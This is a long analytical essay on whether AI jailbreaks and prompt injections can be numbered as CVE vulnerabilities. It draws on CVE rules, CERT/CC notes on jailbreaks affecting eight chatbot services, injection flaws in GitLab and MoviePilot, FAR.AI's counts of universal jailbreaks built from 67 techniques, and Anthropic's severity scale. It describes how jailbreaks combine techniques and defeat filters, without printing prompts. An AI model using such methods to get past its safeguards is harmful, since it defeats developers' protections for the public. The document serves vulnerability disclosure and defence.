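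OpenAI's exclusion of server-side issues comes close to conflicting with rule 4.2.3, under which a type of technology, such as cloud services, can't be the sole reason for a decision. The policy avoids an outright conflict by allowing exceptions. The jailbreak exclusion is easier to defend because OpenAI bases it on the kind of problem, not the technology.

If a CNA refuses to assign a CVE ID to a flaw that is already public, a Root takes over the decision. If the Root determines that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign it a CVE ID.

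Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could leak private information that ChatGPT keeps about users between conversations. Keller explains that such problems typically receive no CVE IDs because they concern a system's behavior rather than a separate defect that someone can patch. That can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft gave an ID to a prompt injection that leaked data from Copilot, which is also a hosted service. The supplier's policy on hosted services probably matters as much as the nature of the flaw.

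Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, describes Anthropic's scope as vulnerabilities in the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Because this includes services, Anthropic can assign a CVE ID to a server-side flaw in its Claude assistant. The scope does not specify whether a jailbreak of Claude counts as a vulnerability.

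A CNA's scope can be narrower than its name suggests. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry organisation, announced its CNA status as part of its work on the security of AI agents. According to TechInformed, its initial scope covers only vulnerabilities in the Alliance's own software tools, so a researcher who finds a flaw in another company's agent can't get a CVE ID from the Alliance.

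### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language models to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories. The system used an actor-critic pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. It then matched the adversarial records to a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
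|---|---|---|
| Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| **All AI-related records** | **1.57%** | **2,010** |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records were therefore ordinary vulnerabilities in the software used to build or run AI, a category that would include the flaws in PyTorch and Triton. Maugeri also found that adversarial records had become more common since 2024.

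The smaller category is sensitive to classification errors because the system examined so many unrelated records. If it wrongly labelled one ordinary record in 200 as adversarial, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the total it found. Short descriptions make classification harder; the GitLab record, for example, describes the result of the attack but not how it worked. Maugeri recommends more detailed CVE records and suggests future studies also use the full security advisories.

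Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) reports far fewer AI-related CVEs, with four in 2024 and 13 in the part of 2025 it covered. All four from 2024 involved prompt injection. Fluency Security evidently used a much narrower definition, since counting only the flaws in AI libraries and servers would have produced a larger number.

Maugeri found few or no records for some of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy and called for more research and reporting on them. Some records may also be missing because CNAs decided not to assign CVE IDs. A CNA that follows NVIDIA's reasoning will not assign an ID for an attack that extracts training data from a model, however often researchers demonstrate it.

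## Whether a jailbreak can be counted as an individual vulnerability

A jailbreak would fit CVE's list if five things were true of it:

1. It violates a security policy.
2. It affects a product and version that someone can identify.
3. Other people can reproduce it.
4. Someone can tell it apart from other jailbreaks.
5. The developer can fix it without fixing another.

A jailbreak is not a vulnerability if it violates no policy. Jailbreaks that nobody can separate from one another may involve a vulnerability, but nobody can say how many. The case for numbering jailbreaks as individual vulnerabilities is reasonably good except for its last two claims.

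### Which policy a jailbreak violates

CVE's definition of a vulnerability includes behaviors that let someone violate a security policy, and some developers publish detailed policies. After relaunching Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic listed how the model's filters should handle requests about computer security. For example, the filters should block every request for help with ransomware but allow requests to debug a program. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to write ransomware violates this policy.

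It is less clear that this is a security policy in CVE's sense. When a customer of the shop package reads a stranger's order, the stranger loses some privacy. But a user who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot takes nothing from its other users, and anyone later harmed by the answer may never have used the product. One test in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's checklist is whether the attacker gains something like unauthorised data, extra privileges or the ability to run code, and a page of harmful text is none of these.

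The best reply is that a jailbreak can give users abilities that the developer reserved for other people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have roughly the same abilities as those partners. That resembles an ordinary user gaining an administrator's powers, and CVE rule 4.1.2 lists increased access for an attacker as an example of a security impact. The reply doesn't apply to jailbreaks that give users no reserved abilities, such as one that only makes a chatbot swear.

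Even a detailed policy can leave it unclear whether a jailbreak violated it. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and concluded that the technique had only bypassed the safety margin. By Anthropic's account, then, the technique got past a safeguard but obtained nothing the safeguard was meant to protect. Whether it violated the policy depends on whether the policy covers everything the filters block or only what Anthropic wants to keep from attackers.

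Many products have much vaguer policies. Sven Cattell, who leads DEF CON's AI Village, complained that documentation of what models should do is "fragmented", according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. But CVE also accepts implicit policies, and a homework assistant for children clearly has one against helping them make weapons. A CNA could reasonably find a policy violation in the most serious jailbreaks, although suppliers such as OpenAI exclude them.

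### Whether rule 4.1.6 excludes jailbreaks

A jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability even if it violates a policy. Under rule 4.1.6 of the CVE Program, CNAs should not treat merely bypassing "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. An exploit mitigation makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Exceptions include a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in how a product implements the technique.

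Filters are detection techniques, and their developers don't expect them to be perfect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

A more useful reading of "inherently imperfect" is that the technique lets some attacks through even when programmers implement it correctly. If the phrase meant only that attacks sometimes succeed, it would describe all software. On the narrower reading, the rule covers filters, because even a correctly built filter misjudges some requests, while a correct password check never accepts a wrong password.

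Safety training is a harder case. It makes harmful text unlikely but leaves the model able to write it, much as an exploit mitigation leaves a flaw in place. It also fails some of the time, however well the developer carries it out. On the other hand, refusing a request is part of how the product itself should behave, rather than a protection for some other component. The shop package's refusal to show a customer someone else's order is similar.

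The rule's likely purpose doesn't settle whether it covers safety training. If an attacker bypasses a mitigation to exploit a buffer overflow, the overflow can have its own CVE ID, so little is lost by not numbering the bypass. A jailbreak has no such underlying entry, because nobody has numbered the model's ability to write harmful text. But there is also no underlying entry when a virus scanner misses a new virus, and the rule surely excludes that case. There is no end to the inputs that a scanner or a model could misclassify, so the rule probably covers safety training too.

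The exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques offers little help in counting jailbreaks individually. Guardrails that fail against some prompts may still stop most of them, so Vassilev's proof doesn't necessarily show that guardrails are fundamentally ineffective. If they were, the vulnerability would be the decision to rely on them, and it would count as one vulnerability however many jailbreaks demonstrated it. The exception for faulty implementations is more useful, but only for the few jailbreaks that depend on ordinary programming errors.

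The rule had a different exception until August 2026. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0* allowed CNAs to count a bypass if the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails. A developer's promise to block a particular published prompt might have met this condition, but a general promise to refuse harmful requests doesn't specify a pattern.

CNAs sometimes assign CVE IDs to bypasses anyway. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62002* (2025) concerns a product that detects ransomware by counting how many files have changed. An attacker who encrypted a single large file could stay below the threshold, which looks like a bypass of an imperfect detector. Rule 4.1.6 is only a recommendation, and rule 4.4.3 favours assigning an ID when a case remains unclear, so a CNA could justify assigning one to a jailbreak.

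### Naming the product and version

A CVE record must identify at least one affected product. Rule 5.1.3 lets CNAs do this with version numbers or dates, and dates suit hosted assistants. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July with an additional safeguard against Amazon's technique. A CVE record for that technique could list the affected product as Fable 5 before 1 July, with the tag that CVE requires for products available only as hosted services.

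The US government treated the jailbreak as a problem with a particular model. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, the first time it had used export controls to restrict an AI model. People still dispute how serious the jailbreak was, but not which product the researchers jailbroke.

However, a product name and date may not fully identify the system that was attacked. A hosted assistant combines a model with filters, hidden instructions and settings. The developer can change any of these without renaming the product, or test a change on only some users. Other hosted services have this problem too, and it didn't prevent a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot from getting a CVE ID. The developer can usually work out when it made a change, but an outside researcher can only report the date of a test.

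Downloadable models have exact versions, but jailbreaks of them can be harder to count as vulnerabilities for another reason. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can retrain it or remove its filters, so a jailbreak gives them little they couldn't get anyway. That makes it hard to say whose policy the jailbreak violates, unless a company has built the model into a service for the public.

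### Reproducing the result

Some jailbreaks are easy to reproduce. CERT/CC, a centre that has helped researchers and suppliers coordinate the disclosure of flaws since 1988, published a note on a jailbreak called Time Bandit, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Its staff made the attack work several times in a row.

Other jailbreaks work only some of the time, because a model's output is partly random. If a prompt succeeds one time in five, an attacker who tries it ten times has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, so the low rate offers little protection. But a tester who tries it only twice has a 64 percent chance of seeing it fail both times and may wrongly reject the report.

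Attacks on ordinary software can also be unreliable. The attack on a program's temporary file, for example, works only if the attacker acts during a brief pause. CVE's rules require reasonable evidence but set no minimum success rate, so an unreliable jailbreak could still qualify. Cattell and colleagues, by contrast, proposed a statistical threshold for AI flaws.

Deciding what counts as the same jailbreak is harder. Some jailbreaks take several messages, and the attacker adapts each one to the model's previous answer, so two testers can follow the same method without sending any identical sentences. They have then reproduced a method of attack, which is closer to an ATLAS technique than to a CVE entry.

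### Telling two jailbreaks apart

The simplest way to distinguish jailbreaks is by their exact text, but then anyone can create a new one by changing a comma. CVE has assigned IDs to some very small flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2025-1716* (2025) describes one in picklescan, a program that checks model files for dangerous code. Picklescan's list of unsafe components left out one item, Python's package installer.

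By analogy, each wording that a filter fails to block could have its own ID. But there are too many ways to phrase a request for anyone to check them all, while picklescan's makers can at least go through the components that Python commonly provides and decide which are unsafe.

People could instead count the techniques behind the prompts, but attackers combine techniques. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public.

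Six jailbreak techniques can be used alone or together in 63 ways (2⁶ − 1), even if the order makes no difference. If all 63 worked, a list could count 63 jailbreaks or six techniques, and neither figure would show how many faults the model had.

Counting faults would require knowing why each jailbreak works. The forum post *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* recommends treating two kinds of failure as separate problems with separate solutions. In one, training never settled how the model should behave in an unusual situation, such as when a user claims to be under threat. In the other, the attack exploits how the model processes its input. The post points out that the word "jailbreak" does not match either kind exactly. A record of a successful jailbreak may not show which kind of failure caused it.

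In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando complains that jailbreak research has turned into a competition and encourages researchers to look for new vulnerabilities instead. The contrast makes sense only if a new working jailbreak is not necessarily a new vulnerability.

A supporter of individual IDs could reply that CVE does not require knowing the cause in the code. Rule 5.1.1 recommends only enough information to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones, and outsiders often describe flaws in products whose code they have never seen. A CNA could write different descriptions for a jailbreak that evades a filter and one that overcomes safety training.

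That is enough to tell attacks apart, but it does not always show how many flaws they exploit. The ten reports about the shop package each named a different order number, and only the missing check in the code showed that they concerned one vulnerability.

### What counts as a repair

CVE settles such cases mainly by asking what a developer could fix separately. In the earlier example of ten prompts that worked on one model, seven stopped working after the developer retrained it. Those seven would still be separate vulnerabilities if the developer could have fixed each without fixing the others.

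An engineer could, in a trivial sense, fix one prompt on its own by adding a filter that blocks it word for word. The other nine would still work. Counting this way gives ten vulnerabilities, and each reworded prompt would add another. The shop's programmer could likewise have blocked order 1042 and left all the other orders exposed, but that wouldn't have repaired the fault, because the check would still be missing. Blocking one prompt probably leaves the underlying fault in place too, but the engineer can't identify that fault.

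A filter that detects a whole technique is a better candidate. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained an improved filter in less than three weeks. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, which is good evidence that a developer can target one jailbreak.

It is weaker evidence that the repair was independent. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so it evidently reacts to more than Amazon's technique and may have stopped other, unreported jailbreaks. To find out, Anthropic would need to test other jailbreaks with and without the new filter.

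Even with such tests, the count could depend on what the testers meant by "fixed". These invented figures show how often three jailbreaks work before and after two alternative repairs:

| Jailbreak | Before | After a filter aimed at A | After retraining the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 12% |
| B | 70% | 15% | 4% |
| C | 60% | 55% | 18% |

Suppose a CNA considers a jailbreak fixed if it works less than 10 percent of the time. The filter fixes only A and the retraining fixes only B, so A and B are two vulnerabilities. If the limit is 20 percent instead, the filter fixes both A and B, and the retraining fixes all three. Neither repair then fixes A or B alone, so the CNA would have reason to give them one ID. CVE's rules don't include such a limit, since a repair to ordinary software usually either stops an attack or doesn't.

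Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google about how much one repair can achieve, but neither position helps the case for giving each jailbreak its own ID. Google says that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. If so, a developer may have no quick way to fix a single jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, in which case one repair may fix many.

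Supporters of individual IDs can still reasonably answer that vulnerabilities fixed by one large repair count separately if smaller repairs were possible. Retraining is like the redesign of the theatre program, which would remove all its SQL injections but leave each with its own ID. A narrow filter is like a smaller repair. The comparison works if engineers have built such a filter and shown that it leaves other jailbreaks largely unaffected.

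For most jailbreaks, nobody has shown this, and rule 4.2.12 recommends a single ID when a CNA is uncertain. Applied literally, the rule could put nearly every jailbreak of a model under one ID. The record might never list a fixed version, because some jailbreaks would still work after each round of retraining. Rule 4.2.8 would let the CNA treat the remaining jailbreaks as either the old vulnerability or a new one. If the CNA kept the old ID, an administrator comparing two versions would find both listed as vulnerable, even if the newer one resisted almost every known attack.

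### Two jailbreaks in eight services

The count becomes even less certain when the same jailbreak works on several companies' products. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 25 April 2025) lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second affected all of them except Meta AI. Almost identical text worked across the services, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a "systemic weakness".

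CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks one note, but the machine-readable version from CERT/CC lists them as two vulnerabilities. In another version of the data, CERT/CC left the field for CVE IDs empty. A CNA that wanted to assign IDs would have to decide whether the two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw and whether the services share it:

| | One ID across services | Separate IDs for each service |
|---|---|---|
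| The CNA groups the two jailbreaks | 1 | 8 |
| The CNA separates the two jailbreaks | 2 | 15 |

Rule 4.2.12 supports grouping the jailbreaks if the CNA can't tell whether a developer could fix one without the other. To reach a total of 1, the CNA must also group the services. Rule 4.2.14 requires a single ID when several products rely on another product's function or specification and there is no secure way to use it. This rule fits CERT/CC's idea of a systemic weakness only loosely, because the eight services contain language models trained in broadly similar ways, and a similar training method is not a product or specification that they all use.

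Reaching a total of 2 requires the same loose reading of rule 4.2.14, but with the jailbreaks treated as independently fixable. Rule 4.2.13 would also allow one ID per jailbreak if all the services shared the vulnerable code, which is unlikely for competitors that train their own models.

Rule 4.2.13 more naturally leads to 15 IDs, because it recommends separate IDs when products don't share vulnerable code or when the CNA is uncertain. If the jailbreaks are independently fixable, the first gets eight IDs and the second gets seven. The total would fall to 13 if ChatGPT and Copilot ran the same OpenAI model and the CNA treated the model's parameters as shared code.

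A CNA that followed the recommendations for uncertain cases would count eight vulnerabilities, one per service, because it would group the jailbreaks within each service under rule 4.2.12 and keep the services separate under rule 4.2.13. This probably follows the rules most closely when so little is known, but the count matches neither the two attacks that people reported nor the single weakness that CERT/CC suspected.

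In its reply, DeepSeek disputed that there was a vulnerability to count. In the example it addressed, the model had apparently revealed its hidden instructions and internal parameters. DeepSeek determined that the model had made these up and no information had leaked, so it considered the attack a traditional jailbreak and not "an architectural-level vulnerability".

The point about the leak is relevant because exposing real secrets would have been a more conventional security impact. The distinction between a jailbreak and an architectural flaw is less useful, since CVE covers both small coding errors and faulty designs. DeepSeek didn't deny that the jailbreak worked, but CERT/CC recorded the company as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak. The main text still names DeepSeek among the affected services. Leaving out that case would reduce the total from 15 to 14.

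The note says various suppliers changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it doesn't specify what they changed. The only supplier statement it reproduces is DeepSeek's. One company may have added a filter while another retrained its model. Without knowing what each company changed, an outside CNA can't tell whether the two jailbreaks needed separate fixes or whether any company fixed them completely.

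### One jailbreak in one product

The Time Bandit jailbreak, described in CERT/CC note VU#733789 from January 2025, is a better candidate for a single CVE ID. The note names one product, ChatGPT-4o, and CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak. The note reports that OpenAI mitigated the problem, but it gives no fixed version or description of the change.

Whether this jailbreak counts as one vulnerability or two is still debatable. CERT/CC lists two in its machine-readable version because users could start the jailbreak either by prompting the model directly or through ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI could presumably have closed the search route by switching off search, leaving the direct route open. But both routes led to the same kind of conversation, so a repair to the model might have closed both.

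Two IDs would make sense if the search function had its own fault, but one would be better if it was only another way to give the same model the same kind of text. Two pages of the theatre program shared an ID for a similar reason: they called the same faulty function. An outsider can't tell which is true of the search function, so under rule 4.2.12, one ID is the better choice.

### Jailbreaks that depend on programming errors

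In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt and stated that it violated the usage policies, but then answered it. This suggests a more ordinary kind of flaw, because the safeguard detected the prompt but didn't stop the answer. CERT/CC doesn't explain why. Perhaps the software that removed the prompt did not cancel the request to the model.

If so, a programmer could correct the software without retraining the model or making the filter better at recognising attacks. The correction would stop only the attacks that the filter already recognised. The flaw would be an independently fixable vulnerability, and the exception in rule 4.1.6 for faulty implementations would apply.

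CVE already includes similar errors in other filters. The OWASP Core Rule Set helps web firewalls recognise attacks. No set of rules can recognise them all, but specific mistakes in this one have their own CVE entries. NVD's *CVE-2026-33691* (2026) covers rules that did not allow for extra spaces in file names when checking the type of an uploaded file. vuln.today's *CWE-794* describes CVE-2026-21876, in which a rule overwrote its own stored values while checking a request with several parts, so some attacks got through. The developers fixed both mistakes in numbered versions.

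A comparable error in a chatbot might be a bug that makes a filter check only the last message in a conversation when it should check every message. Fifty differently worded jailbreaks could exploit this bug, and one fix would stop all of them from exploiting it. If the filter instead read the whole conversation and wrongly judged it harmless, there might be no faulty line of code to fix.

These two failures can look identical from outside, so perhaps only the developer can count them correctly. Participants in the DEF CON trial had this problem with OLMo because they didn't know about the filter setting behind many of their reports.

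A backdoor deliberately trained into a model, the exception NVIDIA allows, can also come close to being an individual vulnerability. If a secret phrase makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, anyone who knows the phrase can reproduce the flaw.

Universal jailbreaks that work on many companies' models are the hardest to count as individual vulnerabilities. Their breadth makes them more serious, but it also means a CNA may have no single product or fix to attach an ID to.

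## Whether jailbreaks can be counted by class or technique

Counting jailbreaks by type avoids most of the difficulties of numbering them individually. A type doesn't need an affected version, and nobody has to show that a developer could fix one jailbreak without fixing another. But someone has to decide what the types are, and existing lists range from one type to several dozen.

### Where the catalogs put jailbreaks

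MITRE's ATLAS catalog has a single technique for all jailbreaks, AML.T0054. OWASP treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, so its ranking of ten risks has no separate entry for them. A count by OWASP risk therefore uses the same category for a user talking a chatbot into swearing and a stranger's email making an assistant leak files.

CWE has no obvious place for jailbreaks, as none of its four AI-specific entries is about them. The nearest is CWE-1427, which covers prompt injection, but MITRE notes there that jailbreaks may have a different weakness as their root cause. A chatbot can distinguish users' text from the developer's instructions and still give a user a forbidden answer.

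The CVE records that cite CWE-1427 also tend to concern applications. Two of the recent ones that CIRCL lists are for GitLab and MoviePilot, a program that manages film downloads. In GitLab, a logged-in user could add text to an AI agent's instructions and possibly cause commands to run under other people's names. In MoviePilot, instructions hidden in a web page could lead its assistant to run commands on the computer. Both records list affected versions, and GitLab's also lists three fixed ones.

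Other CWE entries fit some jailbreaks. CWE-1426, on unvalidated model output, might apply if a chatbot's maker did not filter its answers. CWE-1039, on altered inputs to recognition systems, arguably applies when a jailbreak gets past a filter that classifies prompts, but it fits less well when an attacker overcomes the model's safety training. Almost any jailbreak could go under CWE-693, the broad pillar for failed protection mechanisms. Two analysts could reasonably choose different entries for the same jailbreak.

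### One class, whatever people find or fix

If all jailbreaks belong to one class, the count stays at one however many jailbreaks people find or developers fix. Tests by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, show how much information this loses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same jailbreaks on models from four companies. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

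In one part of the tests, testers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Someone using ATLAS would list the same single technique for both models and miss both the improvement in biology and the lack of improvement elsewhere.

A broad class can still help people plan. A company that has never tested its chatbot for jailbreaks can learn from ATLAS that it should, but it needs more detail to choose defences. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that every weakness the tests found belonged to a known class of attack that already has defences. If so, a developer could use a list of these classes to decide what to build, without knowing how many prompts in each class work.

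### Lists with more types

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) sorts jailbreaks into five categories of technique, based on the level of language the attacker manipulates, from spelling to the use of language in context. It classifies the intended harm separately, because one technique can cause different harms and different techniques can cause the same harm. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, based on the main way a prompt gets past the safeguards.

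MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, classifies attacks by how they work when someone uses the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes eight categories, each divided into narrower types called leaves. Version 1.0 of the test covers at least one leaf in every category.

Five, seven and eight are all reasonable totals because each list groups the same attacks by a different principle, but none of these totals is evidence of how many faults a model has.

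These lists are harder to use for counting when attacks combine techniques. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* acknowledges that they often do, so an analyst could count one attack under several techniques. MLCommons requires a deterministic rule for classifying attacks, so two people following it should classify an attack the same way and get the same counts. But if each attack can have only one category, an attack that relies on two mechanisms is counted under only one of them.

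MLCommons keeps its selection of attacks secret, which is sensible for a security test but means outsiders can't check whether two of the attacks are really different. MLCommons (2026) has also invited researchers to propose new techniques for later versions, so the list may grow partly because more people contribute.

Even a detailed list can have very broad entries. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) examines a classification of attacks on language models and finds 60 catch-all entries, each covering at least ten distinct techniques. The paper recommends splitting the largest ones, including an entry for altered images that it would divide into four. That split would add three types to the list without anyone discovering a new attack.

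### 67 techniques and their combinations

FAR.AI compiled 67 jailbreak techniques for its tests, adapting most of them from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can deliver a harmful request on their own. The other 44 support an attack, change its form or follow it up.

Attackers usually combine techniques, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Someone who chooses up to three of the 67, ignoring their order, has this many options:

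- One technique: 67
- Two techniques: 67 × 66 ÷ 2 = 2,211
- Three techniques: 67 × 66 × 65 ÷ 6 = 47,905
- **Total: 50,183**

Some of these sets contain none of the 23 techniques that can carry a request, so they aren't complete attacks. Excluding them still leaves 35,949 sets, and an attacker can also use more than three techniques.

Timm and colleagues built each attack from one of the 23 main techniques, any number of 21 optional additions, at most one of 17 changes of form, and at most one of six follow-ups. If every combination were valid, there would be 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7, or about 6.1 billion, where the 18 and the 7 include the option of using none. Excluding the many invalid combinations leaves hundreds of millions.

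Discovering one new technique can greatly increase a count of combinations. With up to three techniques per attack, a 68th technique would add 2,279 sets to the existing 50,183. As an optional addition in FAR.AI's larger scheme, it could roughly double the number of attacks, because every existing attack could be used with or without it.

Repairs have similarly uneven effects. A filter trained to recognise one of the 67 techniques would block 2,212 of the 50,183 sets if it recognised the technique in every combination, but only one set if it recognised the technique only when an attacker used it alone.

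Counting the 67 techniques gives a steadier total, but the techniques don't correspond to flaws in a model. FAR.AI measured how much each technique helped by comparing the success rates of attacks with and without it. Some made almost no difference or made attacks less likely to succeed. Others worked well on one model or in one field but not in another. A model might also resist each technique used alone but fail against a combination, so FAR.AI recommends testing combinations.

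FAR.AI's count of 67 does not cover every existing technique, because it leaves out automated methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. Such a method could be listed as one technique yet produce new text every time someone runs it.

### What a count of successful jailbreaks depends on

Nobody could test hundreds of millions of attacks, so FAR.AI tried 1,000 that a computer had assembled at random and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The table shows how many were universal:

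| Model | Random attacks (1,000) | Tester's attacks (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals are much more informative than a single ATLAS technique. They come with the number of attempts, and every model faced the same attacks, so they are good evidence that Grok 4.5 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in July 2026.

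These counts are poor estimates of how many jailbreaks exist. About 6.3 percent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal. At that rate, 100 million possible attacks would include 6.3 million universal jailbreaks. For Fable 5, finding none in 1,000 random attempts suggests that the true share is probably below about 0.3 percent, which would still allow up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million attacks. These figures are rough because FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over the 23 main techniques, and the valid combinations may not be spread that way.

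The total also depends on how people search. On Grok 4.5, the tester's attacks produced six times as many universal jailbreaks as the random ones, from half as many attempts. Timm and colleagues argue that the tester was exploiting the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively, because both had their highest success rates on the same models and in the same fields. Grok 4.5 therefore probably did not have six times as many faults as the random search suggested. But this overlap doesn't show how many faults there were, since one field could contain several.

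The count also depends on the 75 percent threshold. FAR.AI's final test had 72 requests in each field, so a jailbreak had to work on at least 54 of them to count as universal. Other models did the scoring, and they missed 23.6 percent of the successful answers that human reviewers identified. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 80 percent of requests would appear to work on about 61 percent and would probably fail the test. The totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

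Many of the successful attacks may also be near-duplicates. If ten jailbreaks are minor variations on one idea, Timm and colleagues want to treat them as roughly one. They do this with an "effective number", based on how many techniques each pair of jailbreaks shares:

- Overlap = techniques in both jailbreaks ÷ techniques in either
- Effective number = (number of jailbreaks)² ÷ (sum of all overlaps, including each jailbreak's overlap of 1 with itself)

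This simple version weights all jailbreaks equally. FAR.AI's version gives more weight to jailbreaks that are more likely to pass its tests, and ignores techniques that every attack uses.

Suppose jailbreak A uses techniques 1, 2 and 3, B uses 1, 2 and 4, and C uses 5, 6 and 7. A and B share two of the four techniques they use between them, so their overlap is 0.5. C overlaps with neither. Each jailbreak's overlap with itself is 1, and the overlap between A and B is counted once in each direction, so the overlaps sum to 4. The effective number of jailbreaks is 3² ÷ 4, or 2.25.

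This is a sensible way to keep near-duplicates from dominating the results, but a registry could not use a count of 2.25 because it issues whole identifiers. The overlap also measures what attackers put into their prompts, not what is wrong with the model. A and C share no technique but might both succeed because the same filter fails to read part of a conversation, while A and B could defeat different safeguards.

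FAR.AI's main measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which averaged $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the random search. A buyer can compare these figures without knowing how many jailbreaks each model has. But the average is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so it depends on what counts as one. If the 63 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 were really 21, each in three versions, the average would be $174. FAR.AI therefore calculated a second cost that allows for near-duplicates and for the expense of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

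### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Another approach is to grade each jailbreak by severity. Interest in this grew after the suspension of Claude Fable 5. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard within days of the model's release in June that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. When Anthropic didn't move at once to repair the safeguards and take the model down, the Commerce Department imposed its ban on foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from everyone.

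Anthropic described the problem as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, so counting jailbreaks would not have helped.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) when it brought Fable 5 back. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

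### The four axes of Anthropic's scale

Under the draft, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level:

| Axis | What it measures | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | 4 if the output matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work and misuse would have severe consequences; 0 makes the jailbreak CJS-0 |
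| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak | Full score if it is public; 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted researcher keeps it secret |

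The first and third axes concern different skills. A jailbreak might produce work that would impress a security expert (high capability gain) but succeed only for a very experienced user of language models (low ease of weaponization).

Reviewers may raise the resulting level, for example because the developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon, but they may not lower it. In Anthropic's draft, the difficulty of a fix can therefore affect a jailbreak's grade but not the number of jailbreaks. CVE, by contrast, counts vulnerabilities partly by whether they can be fixed separately.

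The grade can change even if the jailbreak and the model's answer stay the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used Java software. In December 2021, when presumably no other tool could find Log4Shell, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every vulnerability scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the grade is CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVE ID has stayed the same throughout.

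### How breadth becomes part of the grade

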